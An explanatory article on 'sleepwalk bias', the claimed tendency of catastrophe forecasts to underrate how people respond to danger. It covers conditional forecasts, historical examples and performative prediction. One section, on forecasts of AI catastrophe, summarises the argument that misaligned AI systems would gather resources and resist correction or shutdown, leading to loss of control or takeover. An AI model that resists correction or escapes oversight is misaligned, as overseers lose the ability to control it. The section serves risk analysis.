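# Sleepwalk bias: do catastrophe forecasts ignore how people respond to danger?

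## What a forecast of catastrophe says

Sleepwalk bias is the alleged tendency of forecasters to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a foreseeable disaster. Stefan Schubert coined the name in 2016, in a short essay about existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Societies do sometimes fail to act on warnings of disaster, and Schubert did not deny this, but he argued that forecasters expect it more often than it happens. Other writers have since argued that forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are too gloomy because they leave out how people act when they are frightened.

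We can partly settle whether catastrophe forecasts ignore people's responses by comparing old forecasts with what happened. But that requires knowing what each forecaster was claiming, which is often unclear with disasters. Someone who gives a disaster a 60% chance may mean that it is 60% likely once people's responses are taken into account, or that it would be 60% likely if nobody acted to prevent it. The right numbers for these two claims can be far apart.

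### Three things a passenger might mean

A car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a brick wall 100 metres ahead, and the driver is looking at a phone. The car will reach the wall in about seven seconds. The passenger shouts, "You're going to hit that wall!" The driver looks up, brakes, and stops well short of the wall.

As a prediction, the passenger's shout was wrong. A prediction is a statement of what will probably happen, all things considered, including how people will react, and drivers who hear a shout like that nearly always brake. But the passenger was surely giving a warning, which is a statement of what will happen unless someone acts. The warning was true even though the car stopped in time.

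An engineer in the other back seat might have said, more carefully, that the chance of a crash is 99% if the driver never brakes and 1% if the driver brakes within three seconds. These are conditional forecasts, probabilities that assume a particular response does or does not happen. Neither figure is the overall chance of a crash, because neither accounts for how likely the driver is to look up and brake.

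In ordinary speech, the same sentence can express all of this, and listeners tend to hear it as a prediction. The Spinoff's *Severe weather warnings aren’t predictions* (2026), an opinion piece from New Zealand, describes the aftermath of Cyclone Vaianu. Authorities had issued warnings and declared states of emergency in parts of the country. In many places the worst did not arrive, and people immediately began to ask whether it had all been an overreaction. The writer complains that the public judges a warning by what happened and not by what could reasonably have happened.

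A warning can be followed by a harmless outcome because of luck or because people responded. Sandbags limit the damage a cyclone does without changing its path, so a town that the storm misses has been lucky. A car that stops before a crash does so because someone braked, and only this kind of outcome is relevant to sleepwalk bias. Treating "probability" and "prediction" as opposites is also a little misleading. "A 20% chance, all things considered" is a prediction, and it differs from a warning because the figure allows for people's reactions.

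Climate scientists distinguish these statements by name. In the *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, a "projection" can be any description of the future and the path to it. It becomes a forecast or prediction only when someone labels it "most likely". The World Bank's climate glossary adds that projections, unlike predictions, rest on assumptions about society and technology that may or may not come true. The closest equivalent to the engineer's 99% is what the IPCC (2014) calls a baseline scenario, which shows how high emissions would go without further climate policy. The panel's glossary describes baseline scenarios as "not intended to be predictions of the future". Imperial College London's March 2020 model of a COVID-19 epidemic that nobody tried to slow is the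 same kind of scenario.

Forecasters also need to define "no response." The IPCC's baseline includes the policies that governments have already passed or plan to adopt, and assumes only that governments add no more. A forecaster who writes "if nothing is done" might mean this, or might mean that people drop the precautions they already take, which would usually be much worse.

### From two conditional forecasts to one prediction

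A prediction can be built out of conditional forecasts, provided one also knows how likely the response is. With P standing for probability and "given" for "on the assumption of", the rule is:

P(disaster) = P(response) × P(disaster given response) + P(no response) × P(disaster given no response)

There are two possible futures, each with its own chance of disaster. The overall chance of disaster is the average of those two chances, weighted by how likely each future is.

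Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody responds and a 10% chance if people respond effectively, and suppose an effective response is 80% likely. The overall chance of disaster is then 20%, with 8 percentage points from the case where people respond effectively (0.8 × 10%) and 12 from the case where they don't (0.2 × 60%). Someone who quotes 60% as a prediction has left out the response, which amounts to giving it zero probability.

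The prediction also equals 60% minus the chance of a response multiplied by the 50 points that the response would remove. The prediction therefore falls further below the warning when people are more likely to respond or when their response reduces the risk more. The table varies the chance of a response and its effect, keeping the no-response figure at 60%.

| Chance that people respond | Prediction if a response cuts the risk to 10% | Prediction if a response cuts the risk only to 40% |
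|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 52% |
| 80% | 20% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% |

In the middle column, if the true chance of a response is 80%, the chance of disaster is 20%. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a response is only 40% will put the chance of disaster at 40%, twice the right figure. This is the mistake Schubert had in mind. Anti-sleepwalk bias is the opposite mistake, expecting people to act when they will not. A forecaster who is certain of a response will put the chance of disaster at 10%, half the right figure.

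In the right-hand column, the same misjudgement about people causes a much smaller error, with a forecast of 52% when the true figure is 44%. Underestimating people's response matters only to the extent that the response works. If nothing anyone could do would help, the probability of catastrophe is the same whether or not people respond, so the forecaster's expectations of governments or the public make no difference. A pessimist may therefore give a high number because they think people will be passive, or because they think people will try hard and fail. Only the first reason is open to the charge of sleepwalk bias, although the two reasons are harder to tell apart when the response consists of inventing a remedy that does not yet exist.

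Two branches are a simplification, because responses can be late, half-hearted or limited to some countries. A forecast can account for this with more branches. For example, a strong and timely response might be 50% likely and leave a 10% risk, a late one 30% likely and leave 40%, and no response 20% likely and leave 60%. The prediction is then 5 + 12 + 12, or 29%. The chance that people respond is still 80%, but the risk is nearly one and a half times that in the two-branch version. Much of the argument over historical cases is about whether people reacted in time, which is easy to confuse with whether they reacted at all.

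The words "given response" can mislead in a subtler way. Drivers who brake hard hit things more often than drivers who don't, because people brake hard when something is in front of them. Anyone who estimated the effect of braking directly from accident records would conclude that brakes are dangerous. The formula needs the chance of a crash if *this* driver, at this distance from the wall, were to brake. Governments also tend to act most forcefully on the dangers that look worst, so a record of forceful responses followed by bad outcomes does not by itself show that responding is useless.

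The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends that forecasters of large disasters give two figures, one assuming that society does not respond and one assuming that it does, so that readers can see both the warning and the allowance for countermeasures. It also suggests that some of the wide spread in estimates of AI risk comes from people assuming different amounts of safety work and regulation without saying so. The essay offers no data for this conjecture, but two people who agree on every number in the calculation could still give estimates of 60% and 20% if only one of them assumes that society will respond.

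If the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a response and 10% with one, the overall risk lies somewhere between 10% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires estimating how likely people are to respond, and sleepwalk bias would be an error in that estimate.

### When an error is a bias

A 20% chance comes up one time in five, so a disaster that strikes after a forecast of 20% does not show that the forecaster was mistaken. A bias is an error that goes in the same direction across many forecasts, so even a clear mistake in a single case cannot establish one. Bathroom scales that read two kilos heavy every morning are biased, whereas scales that read a kilo heavy one morning and a kilo light the next are imprecise.

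Suppose someone gathers a hundred old forecasts that each gave some disaster a 60% chance, and finds that twenty of the disasters happened. If the forecasts had been good predictions, about sixty would have. As predictions, they were too gloomy, but that alone doesn't show *sleepwalk* bias, because there are at least two other possible explanations. The forecasters may have been issuing warnings, in which case 60% was the chance of disaster if nobody responded, and they made no error. Or they may have overestimated the danger itself, and perhaps only 25 of the disasters would have happened even without any response. Showing sleepwalk bias requires evidence that the forecasters meant to predict what would happen, judged the danger about right, and misjudged how people would react. That takes a close look at each case, and usually a guess about what would have happened if people hadn't responded.

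Nobody can test forecasts of the gravest disasters, such as human extinction, by collecting a hundred of them and counting how many came true. Anyone who says that these forecasts suffer from sleepwalk bias is extrapolating from forecasts of smaller problems, and has to argue that the same pattern holds for the gravest ones.

If catastrophe forecasts do ignore how people respond to danger, Schubert thought this would be a *pro tanto* reason to be somewhat less worried. A pro tanto reason counts in one direction but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but that will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought not to tell the joke, even though its being funny is still a reason to tell it. This example is about what to do,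 but the encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons* explains that considerations can also compete over what to believe, and being less worried about a disaster is largely a matter of belief.

The table gives an example of this. A forecaster starts out thinking that people have a 40% chance of responding and that a response would cut the risk to 10%, which makes the prediction 40%. Evidence of sleepwalk bias then persuades them that the chance of a response is really 80%, which alone would lower the prediction to 20%. But if they also learn that a response would cut the risk only to 40%, the prediction becomes 44%, higher than where they started. They were right to account for the bias, and doing so lowered the prediction, but learning that a response would be less effective raised it by more.

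If a forecaster has already assumed an 80% chance of an effective response and arrived at a 20% chance of catastrophe, a reader who then lowers that figure to correct for sleepwalk bias counts the same response twice. The correction applies only to forecasts that left the response out or underestimated it, so it is worth finding out how a forecast was made before adjusting it.

### What forecasts of AI catastrophe are about

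Most forecasts of AI catastrophe concern misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, which has become too capable for people to correct or shut down. Developers train a system rather than writing out its aims, and training can go wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure was harmless and easy to see, but the feared case is a system that resists correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument for expecting resistance. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system that is good enough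 at pursuing goals will tend to gather resources and avoid being stopped, whatever its goal. The paper adds that such a system is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term loss of control for scenarios in which advanced AI comes to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Some experts think this could, at the extreme, end in human extinction.

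Others find that implausible, and Bengio and colleagues report two reasons. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. The first reason concerns the danger and the second concerns the response, so they enter the formula in different places, even if both lead to a low number.

Forecasts also differ in what they count as the disaster. Toby Ord, a philosopher, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that "unaligned artificial intelligence" has about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA was unsure whether that figure covered only systems that seize power against their operators' wishes, or also systems that try to obey but make catastrophic mistakes, or that faithfully serve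 a malicious owner. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that talk of losing control typically concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems, though people could lose control in other ways. A broader definition gives a higher figure and also changes which responses would matter. Better training and monitoring might stop a misaligned system but would do little about an obedient one with a malicious owner.

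## Sleepwalk bias as Stefan Schubert defined it

Schubert set out the idea in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, posted in April 2016 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He thought that those who make predictions of any kind too often assume that people will "sleepwalk into a disaster".

Schubert's examples were Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and exhausted resources, and Y2K, the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. He thought that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard and cleverly to prevent it.

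Marx's prediction fits the idea best because it was partly about people's reactions. Someone who calculated when the oil would run out may have had no view on how people would react, and many who raised the alarm about Y2K were asking for money to fix it, so their statements look more like warnings. Schubert gave each example only a few words and no evidence about what would have happened if people had done nothing, so the examples illustrate his claim but do little to establish it.

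### Why forecasters might make this mistake

Schubert proposed two causes. One is that extrapolating a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. For example, dividing the world's known oil reserves by a year's consumption gives the number of years until the oil runs out. As oil becomes scarcer, though, its price rises, drillers look harder for new fields and drivers buy smaller cars. To include these responses, a forecaster would have to estimate who will react, how soon and with what success.

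In an earlier post, *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, Schubert described a related habit among campaigners against crime or inequality, who tend to say that the problem is getting worse even when it is not. This persuades people because they mind losing something more than failing to gain it, and because they expect any trend to continue until someone intervenes. He thought that most campaigners sincerely believe what they say. If so, a forecaster could start from too steep a trend and also extend it too far, but only the second error involves neglecting how people respond. In the comments, Schubert admitted that the post assumed a general bias towards pessimism, and said he would like to see proper empirical work on it.

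The other cause he proposed is that people switch between predictions and warnings, often without noticing. They may also have a motive to choose the prediction, because it is more alarming. Everyone knows that some action will be taken, so "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" is less frightening than "there will probably be a disaster, all things considered".

This explanation doesn't quite fit the word "bias", since someone who phrases a warning as a prediction may have no false beliefs and may even be exaggerating on purpose. Someone deciding how much to trust a published figure can ignore whether the forecaster believed it, because the figure is too high either way.

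Schubert was unsure whether people who study existential risk share the bias. He thought it would be unsurprising if they did, since the bias seemed common, but also that they had thought about the subject a lot and might have overcome it or even overcorrected. He was a little more definite in a later comment, collected in *All of Stefan_Schubert's Comments + Replies*. Replying to someone who argued that governments would come to play a dominant role in developing advanced AI, he wrote that many people in AI-risk circles had expected governments to be less involved. Sleepwalk bias would produce that sort of expectation, though the remark is one observer's impression.

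### When people really do sleepwalk

Several readers replied with examples of disasters that people had failed to prevent. On 24 April 2016 Schubert added to the post five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, with examples for three of them. The right-hand column of the table applies each condition to the driver heading for a brick wall.

| Sleepwalking is likelier when... | Schubert's examples | In the car |
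|---|---|---|
| the disaster arrives too fast for people to react | none | The passenger shouts when the wall is five metres away. |
| it is unclear whether the disaster will happen, or it is hard to observe | the 2008 financial crisis, possibly artificial general intelligence | Fog hides the wall. |
| people can see the danger, but more immediate concerns matter more to them | climate change | The driver sees the wall and goes back to an urgent message. |
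| conflict or free-riding gets in the way | World War I, climate change | Two people are fighting over the steering wheel. |
| the problem is technically harder than people first thought | none | The brakes are weaker than the driver believes. |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Free-riding means leaving others to provide something that benefits everyone, as when a country keeps its coal plants running while its neighbours cut their emissions.

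Schubert noted that speed, poor visibility and, in a way, low salience affect whether people notice the danger in time, while conflict and technical difficulty affect whether they can then do anything about it. Technical difficulty differs from the other factors because it can make a response fail without making people less likely to try, just as weak brakes make a crash more likely even when the driver brakes. People who try hard and fail aren't sleepwalking in the ordinary sense unless they started too late because they underestimated the difficulty, which is probably the more common way people fail at hard problems.

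Slow disasters give people more time to respond but also attract less attention, so a danger that takes fifty years to arrive is not necessarily easier to avoid than one that takes five. A Wilson Center report describes this lack of attention to "slow problems", in which small changes add up over decades or generations. Political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average and tend to treat these problems as low priority, if they notice them at all. The media mostly ignore them until they cause a disaster with a high death toll.

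### Why the correction differs from one danger to another

Schubert suspected that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers people are likely to sleepwalk into and dangers they are likely to avert. In his words, predicted sleepwalking has "less variance" than actual sleepwalking, meaning that the real chance of sleepwalking varies more from one danger to another than forecasters' estimates of it do.

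Suppose 80% of dangers are easy to see and a single government can deal with them, while the other 20% are hard to see and many rival governments must cooperate to deal with them.

| Kind of danger | Share of dangers | Real chance of sleepwalking | Chance forecasters assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see, one government can act | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| Hard to see, rivals must cooperate | 20% | 70% | 50% |
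| Average over all dangers | | 18% | 42% |

The forecasters in this example have sleepwalk bias, because on average they put the chance at 42% when it is really 18%. But they underestimate sleepwalking for dangers that are hard to see. A reader who knew only the average error and subtracted 24 points from every forecast would lower the estimate for a hard-to-see danger from 50% to 26%, even further from the true 70%.

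Low variance and sleepwalk bias are errors that can occur separately. Forecasters who said 18% for every danger would have the right average but be wrong about each kind of danger. Schubert combined the two errors, concluding that people sometimes underestimate sleepwalking but more often overestimate it. He called the point about variance a guess. If it is right, the average error in past forecasts is a poor guide to any single danger, and the important question for AI is which row of the table it belongs in. Schubert similarly concluded that people should carefully model how much sleepwalking to expect for each existential risk.

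### Scott Adams's stronger law

A reader pointed out that Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, had proposed a similar idea called the "Law of Slow Moving Disasters". According to Adams, "whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming", it finds a way to avoid it. His examples were the famine that the economist Thomas Malthus feared population growth would cause, global nuclear war, running out of oil, and government debt ruining the American economy.

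Other readers criticized the list. One objected that Malthus had said only that food would run out if population grew without limit, not that this was inevitable. Another thought the end of the Cold War was a poor example, since the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised nearly everyone and was hardly a solution that people had found. Adams's evidence on debt was that the deficit was shrinking, but the deficit is the amount a government borrows in a year, so the debt keeps growing as long as there is any deficit. The oil example holds up best, since companies did keep finding new ways to extract oil.

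*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, puts the likely peak of world population at around 10.5 billion later this century, a number that farmers can already feed. Better farming is a response to hunger and high food prices. But if population levels off because couples want smaller families, then the trend would have changed anyway, which is part of why the famine Malthus predicted never came.

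Adams also applied his law to AI. In a phone interview reported in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, he said that the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds our own, was very probable. He expected it to turn out all right, because "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed."

The law depends heavily on what counts as "plenty" of notice and what counts as "fixed". Doctors showed many decades ago that smoking kills, and it still kills people in large numbers. A defender of the law could reply that the tobacco problem is slowly being fixed, and could say of any other disaster that the notice was too short. Defended this way, the law can never be wrong, but it also doesn't help predict whether people will avert the next disaster.

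Schubert replied that his claim was weaker than Adams's, which was about what happens all things considered. He was offering only one reason to think forecasts are too pessimistic, perhaps especially about slow-moving disasters. He allowed that stronger considerations might point the other way, in which case people could be too optimistic about existential risk overall.

The two claims also differ because Adams's law is about what people do, while sleepwalk bias is about what forecasters expect them to do. Suppose people fail to act against 30% of the dangers they can see. Adams's law is then false, but forecasters who expect them to fail against 50% still have sleepwalk bias. If people always succeeded and forecasters knew it, the law would be true and there would be no bias. A single clear counterexample refutes Adams's law but not Schubert's claim, which is only about averages.

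### Failing to act and failing to foresee it

One reader offered four examples of "anti-sleepwalk bias". The crisis that led to World War I lasted more than a month, which might seem long enough for diplomats to settle it. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 while still at war with Britain, although many of its generals had earlier resolved never again to fight on two fronts. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew failed to fill the lifeboats, and the ship carried too few of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could believe that central banks had tamed recessions and so feel free to be reckless.

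Schubert asked whether these were examples of sleepwalking or of a forecasting error. Sleepwalking happens when people fail to act in time against a danger that was visible or had been pointed out. Anti-sleepwalk bias is a mistake a forecaster makes beforehand. If everyone in July 1914 had expected the diplomats to fail, Europe would still have sleepwalked into war, but no forecaster would have been wrong.

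The reader described what an onlooker would have expected in each case ("Surely the diplomats will work something out"), but cited no one who made such a forecast at the time. The lack of lifeboats on the *Titanic* is a weak example because people who thought the ship could not sink were wrong about the ship, whereas anti-sleepwalk bias is a mistake about how people will behave. The traders fit the description better. They expected the authorities to act, the authorities did not do enough, and the expectation encouraged the risk-taking that helped cause the crisis.

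Another reader suggested collecting a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, since anyone can find examples on either side. This reader expected it to be hard. They mentioned climate change as a disaster that had happened despite warnings, and someone else asked whether it had happened. A third person described it as ongoing, with damaged coral reefs and shrinking aquifers, and was asked the same question. One difficulty, then, is that the sample needs a rule for counting disasters that have been only partly averted or have only partly happened.

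### Jon Elster's younger siblings

Social scientists had already described the habit of forgetting that other people will react. Schubert drew the connection in a 2022 comment on the forum post *General equilibrium thinking*, which distinguishes between choosing an action on the assumption that everyone else will carry on as before and choosing it on the assumption that they will adjust. Schubert added that people also adjust to events nobody chose, such as a warning shot, a smaller, visible incident that reveals a larger danger before it arrives. He credited the social theorist Jon Elster with the view that people generally underrate this adjustment.

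The passage is in the chapter on unintended consequences in Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), and its main example is the hog cycle. Farmers must decide a year ahead how many hogs to raise. Suppose the market balances at 100,000 hogs and $100 each, every extra thousand hogs lowers the price by a dollar, and this year's price is $120. Each farmer expects $120 again and raises more hogs, so they bring 120,000 to market and the price falls to $80. They then expect $80 and cut back to 80,000, and the price returns to $120. The swings die out if farmers respond less strongly to prices and grow if they respond more strongly.

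Each farmer adjusts to the price while assuming that all the others will repeat what they did last year. Elster calls this the "younger sibling syndrome", after a remark by the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty that we naturally see other people as younger siblings. We know from our own experience that we deliberate and change our plans, but we find it hard to recognize that others do the same.

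Sleepwalk bias looks like a special case of this, but Elster's syndrome can cause errors in either direction. The hog farmer is too optimistic after a good year and too pessimistic after a bad one. Many of Elster's other examples concern policies that people undo by adjusting to them. A government makes it illegal to dismiss anyone who has worked somewhere for two years, and employers switch to temporary contracts. A city builds a highway to relieve congestion, and more people drive. The officials were too optimistic because they forgot that people would react.

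Neglecting people's reactions makes a forecast of disaster too gloomy only if those reactions mostly reduce the danger. Schubert's argument needs that premise, and Elster doesn't supply it. The premise is plausible for a flood or a fuel shortage, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome, but less plausible when a frightened government's natural reaction is to mobilise its army, as in 1914.

Elster also thought the error may end once people understand it. If all the farmers realise that the others reason the same way, they can all expect $100 and raise 100,000 hogs between them, which makes the expectation come true. This gives some support to Schubert's suggestion that people who have thought a lot about existential risk may have overcome sleepwalk bias.

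### Optimism bias and normalcy bias

Two biases from psychology are easy to confuse with these. Optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate the chance that bad things will happen to oneself. Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on much as usual, and so to underestimate a disaster or discount warnings of it. For instance, people who have lived through several small floods may assume that no flood will be worse than those they have seen.

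Both are errors about danger, typically made by the people in its path, whereas sleepwalk bias is a forecaster's error about how other people will behave. Suppose a river is about to flood a town of a thousand people. A resident who stays home because the water has never reached the house before is showing normalcy bias. If 100 people stay for reasons like this, but an official had expected 600 to, the official may have sleepwalk bias.

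Optimism and normalcy bias are therefore among the causes of sleepwalking, and a forecaster who knows about them has good reason to expect some of it. The official overestimated how many people these biases would keep at home.

Anti-sleepwalk bias and optimism bias both lead forecasters to underestimate the risk of catastrophe, but for different reasons. If a distracted driver is heading for a wall, a passenger with optimism bias thinks the wall is further away than it is, while one with anti-sleepwalk bias is too confident that the driver will look up. Better information about the wall would help only the first passenger.

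One person can have several of these biases at once. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post, lists optimism bias among the errors that may distort judgements of existential risk from AI. Optimism bias might lead an AI researcher to underrate the danger of their own systems, and sleepwalk bias might lead the same researcher to underrate how hard governments would work to contain a dangerous system. The first error would lower the researcher's forecast of catastrophe and the second would raise it, so correcting only for sleepwalk bias could make the forecast less accurate.

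## Forecasts that change what they forecast

People respond to forecasts as well as to dangers. A self-defeating prediction changes what people do in a way that makes the prediction less likely to come true. For example, according to Econlib, an economics reference site, twentieth-century warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation helped spur the farm research that made it unlikely. The sociologist Robert Merton described such predictions in a 1936 article on unanticipated consequences, and later named the reverse case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers hear that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails.

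A forecaster with sleepwalk bias leaves out how people respond to danger, and part of that response may be to the forecast itself. Even a forecaster who understands this has a problem, because publishing an estimate of the risk can change the risk.

### Whether a published forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem has no solution. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change what businesses and consumers did, and so change the outcome. If the forecaster adjusted for the reaction, people would react to the adjusted forecast, which would need adjusting again, and so on. In *Reflexive Prediction*, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani traced the belief that correct public prediction is impossible to this infinite regress.

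Grunberg and Modigliani had already answered the argument in 1954, and the social scientist Herbert Simon published a similar answer the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't influence events because forecasters keep them to themselves. They asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true.

Take a disaster that has a 60% chance of happening if nobody responds and a 10% chance if people do, as in the earlier two-branch example. Suppose also that the chance of a response equals whatever risk the forecaster announces, so that people are more likely to act when the forecast is worse. If the forecaster announces p, the true risk becomes:

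f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

| Announced risk | True risk after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 60% if the forecaster says nothing, and each percentage point of announced risk leads people to take precautions that lower the true risk by half a point. Announcing 60% then cuts the risk to 30%, and announcing 10% cuts it only to 55%, so both forecasts are wrong. A published forecast p is accurate if it equals the risk that results from publishing it, so p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. The forecaster can announce 40% and be right, because that figure already allows for how people react to it.

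In this example the regress is harmless. Starting from 60%, the forecaster revises to 30%, then 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and each error is half the size of the one before. But people might react more strongly. Suppose the risk starts at 100% and falls by 1.5 points for each point announced, until it reaches zero. Announcing 40% is still consistent, since 100 − 60 = 40. But a forecaster who starts at 50% revises to 25%, 62.5%, about 6% and about 91%, then swings between 0% and 100% indefinitely, much like hog farmers who overreact to last year's price. Repeated adjustment can therefore fail to find the right figure even when one exists.

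### Why a sudden jump matters

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's proof with a drawing. A square has the announced risk along the bottom and the true risk up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. The two figures are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line drawn within the square from the left edge to the right edge starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, and that point is a consistent forecast.

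Keeping the pencil on the paper corresponds to continuity, which means that a small enough change in the announced figure changes the true risk only slightly. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on a general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of many quantities at once.

If the true risk does not change continuously with the announced risk, there may be no forecast that stays correct once announced. Suppose a government acts on a danger only if forecasters put the risk at 30% or more, and acting lowers the risk from 60% to 10%. If the forecast is below 30%, the true risk is 60%, and if it is 30% or more, the true risk is 10%, so no forecast can be correct.

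Rules like this are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. Governments rarely follow such exact thresholds, and if forecasters are unsure where a government will act, the jump in risk becomes a steep slope. Suppose the risk falls steadily from 60% to 10% as the announced figure rises from 28% to 32%. A consistent forecast now exists, at about 30.4%. But announcing 30% gives a true risk of 35%, and announcing 31% gives 22.5%. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest whole number will therefore miss by at least five points, which in practice is little better than having no consistent forecast.

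Perdomo proved that a forecaster can get around the jump by choosing the announcement at random. In the government example, the forecaster would announce 29% about two times in five and 30% otherwise. The announced figures and the true risks would both average a little under 30%. This is a weak kind of accuracy, since anyone who hears "about 30%" faces a risk of either 60% or 10%. Perdomo makes the same criticism and shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this sort while being no more informative than a coin toss.

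### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call this problem performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They focus on statistical models that make predictions about many people. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but the new model changes the bank's lending again, which is another form of the forecaster's regress.

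A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produced would leave it unchanged, as is true of the 40% forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people's behaviour doesn't shift too sharply with the predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. For a single forecast scored by its squared error, the true risk must change by less than a point for each point announced. It changes by half a point in the first example above, which is within the limit, and by a point and a half in the one that ends in wild swings, which is not. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of standard learning methods reaches stability without such a limit on how people react.

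A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. Forecasts can be scored by the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a disaster as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. In the 60%-and-10% example, announcing 40% earns an average score of 0.24. Announcing 42.5% does slightly better, because it lowers the true risk to 38.75% and rarer disasters are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, which means improving the score by pushing events towards an outcome that is easier to forecast. The gain here is trivial, but a forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy would have some reason to distort the figure slightly.

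All these calculations assume that the forecaster knows how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must also know how much people will believe the forecast, and that the correct figure is different for every degree of belief. If people in the example react to only half of what they hear, the consistent forecast is 48%, and a forecaster who announces 40% leaves the true risk at 50%. A correct figure can therefore exist even if no forecaster ever finds it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, was more pessimistic, showing that even in well-behaved model economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

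The 1954 result implies that forecasters can in principle allow for the reaction to their own forecasts, so they can't excuse a gloomy figure by saying that publication always spoils predictions. But doing this well requires estimating how the public will react, and critics who allege sleepwalk bias say forecasters get that estimate wrong.

### Predictions as a way to persuade people

A forecaster who cares more about preventing a disaster than about being right has a reason not to announce the consistent forecast. In the example, announcing a 100% risk lowers the actual risk to 10%, which is lower than it would be after any other forecast.

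Schubert thought that predicting a disaster moves people more than warning of one does. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he suggested that such predictions tend to defeat themselves, and that this may be why people make them.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a similar dilemma for climate scientists. They tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. The essay's explanation is that a public forecast that took new climate policies into account might calm the worries that drive those policies. This is a plausible reading of the scientists' motives, but the essay quotes none of them. The same pattern would appear if journalists picked the most alarming results.

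Schubert's claim that predictions persuade better than warnings also rests on argument rather than experiment, and there are reasons to doubt it. Taken literally, a 90% chance of disaster "all things considered" means that people will probably try to prevent the disaster and fail, which could discourage them. A warning that the risk is 90% if nobody acts and 10% if people do gives them a much clearer reason to act. Predictions probably persuade better only if listeners hear "90%" as a measure of danger and don't consider the assumptions behind it.

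The loss of accuracy is easier to work out. Suppose a forecaster announces 60% for each of ten dangers like the one in the example. Each announcement lowers the true risk to 30%, so about three of the disasters happen instead of the six forecast. People who keep score may then decide to halve whatever this forecaster says next. Announcing 60% would then lower the risk only to 45%, and even announcing 100% would lower it only to 35%, so the forecaster could no longer get it down to 30%. How quickly a real audience would lose trust is less clear, since few people keep score and some would credit the forecaster with preventing the disasters that didn't happen.

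A warning that honestly states its condition, such as "60% if nobody acts", should stay credible for longer, because it is still true after people act and nothing happens. This works only if the audience remembers the condition, and the New Zealanders who complained about the cyclone warnings evidently forgot it.

### What conditional forecasts can and cannot fix

Forecasters can avoid most of these difficulties by stating the risk for each response. The figures "60% without a response, 10% with one" don't become false when people respond, because publishing them changes whether people respond but not the risk in either case. According to the essay on self-defeating predictions, conditional forecasts are also more useful to decision-makers because they show how much action would help. A minister who hears only "20%" can't tell whether a new policy would remove nearly all the risk or hardly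 any of it.

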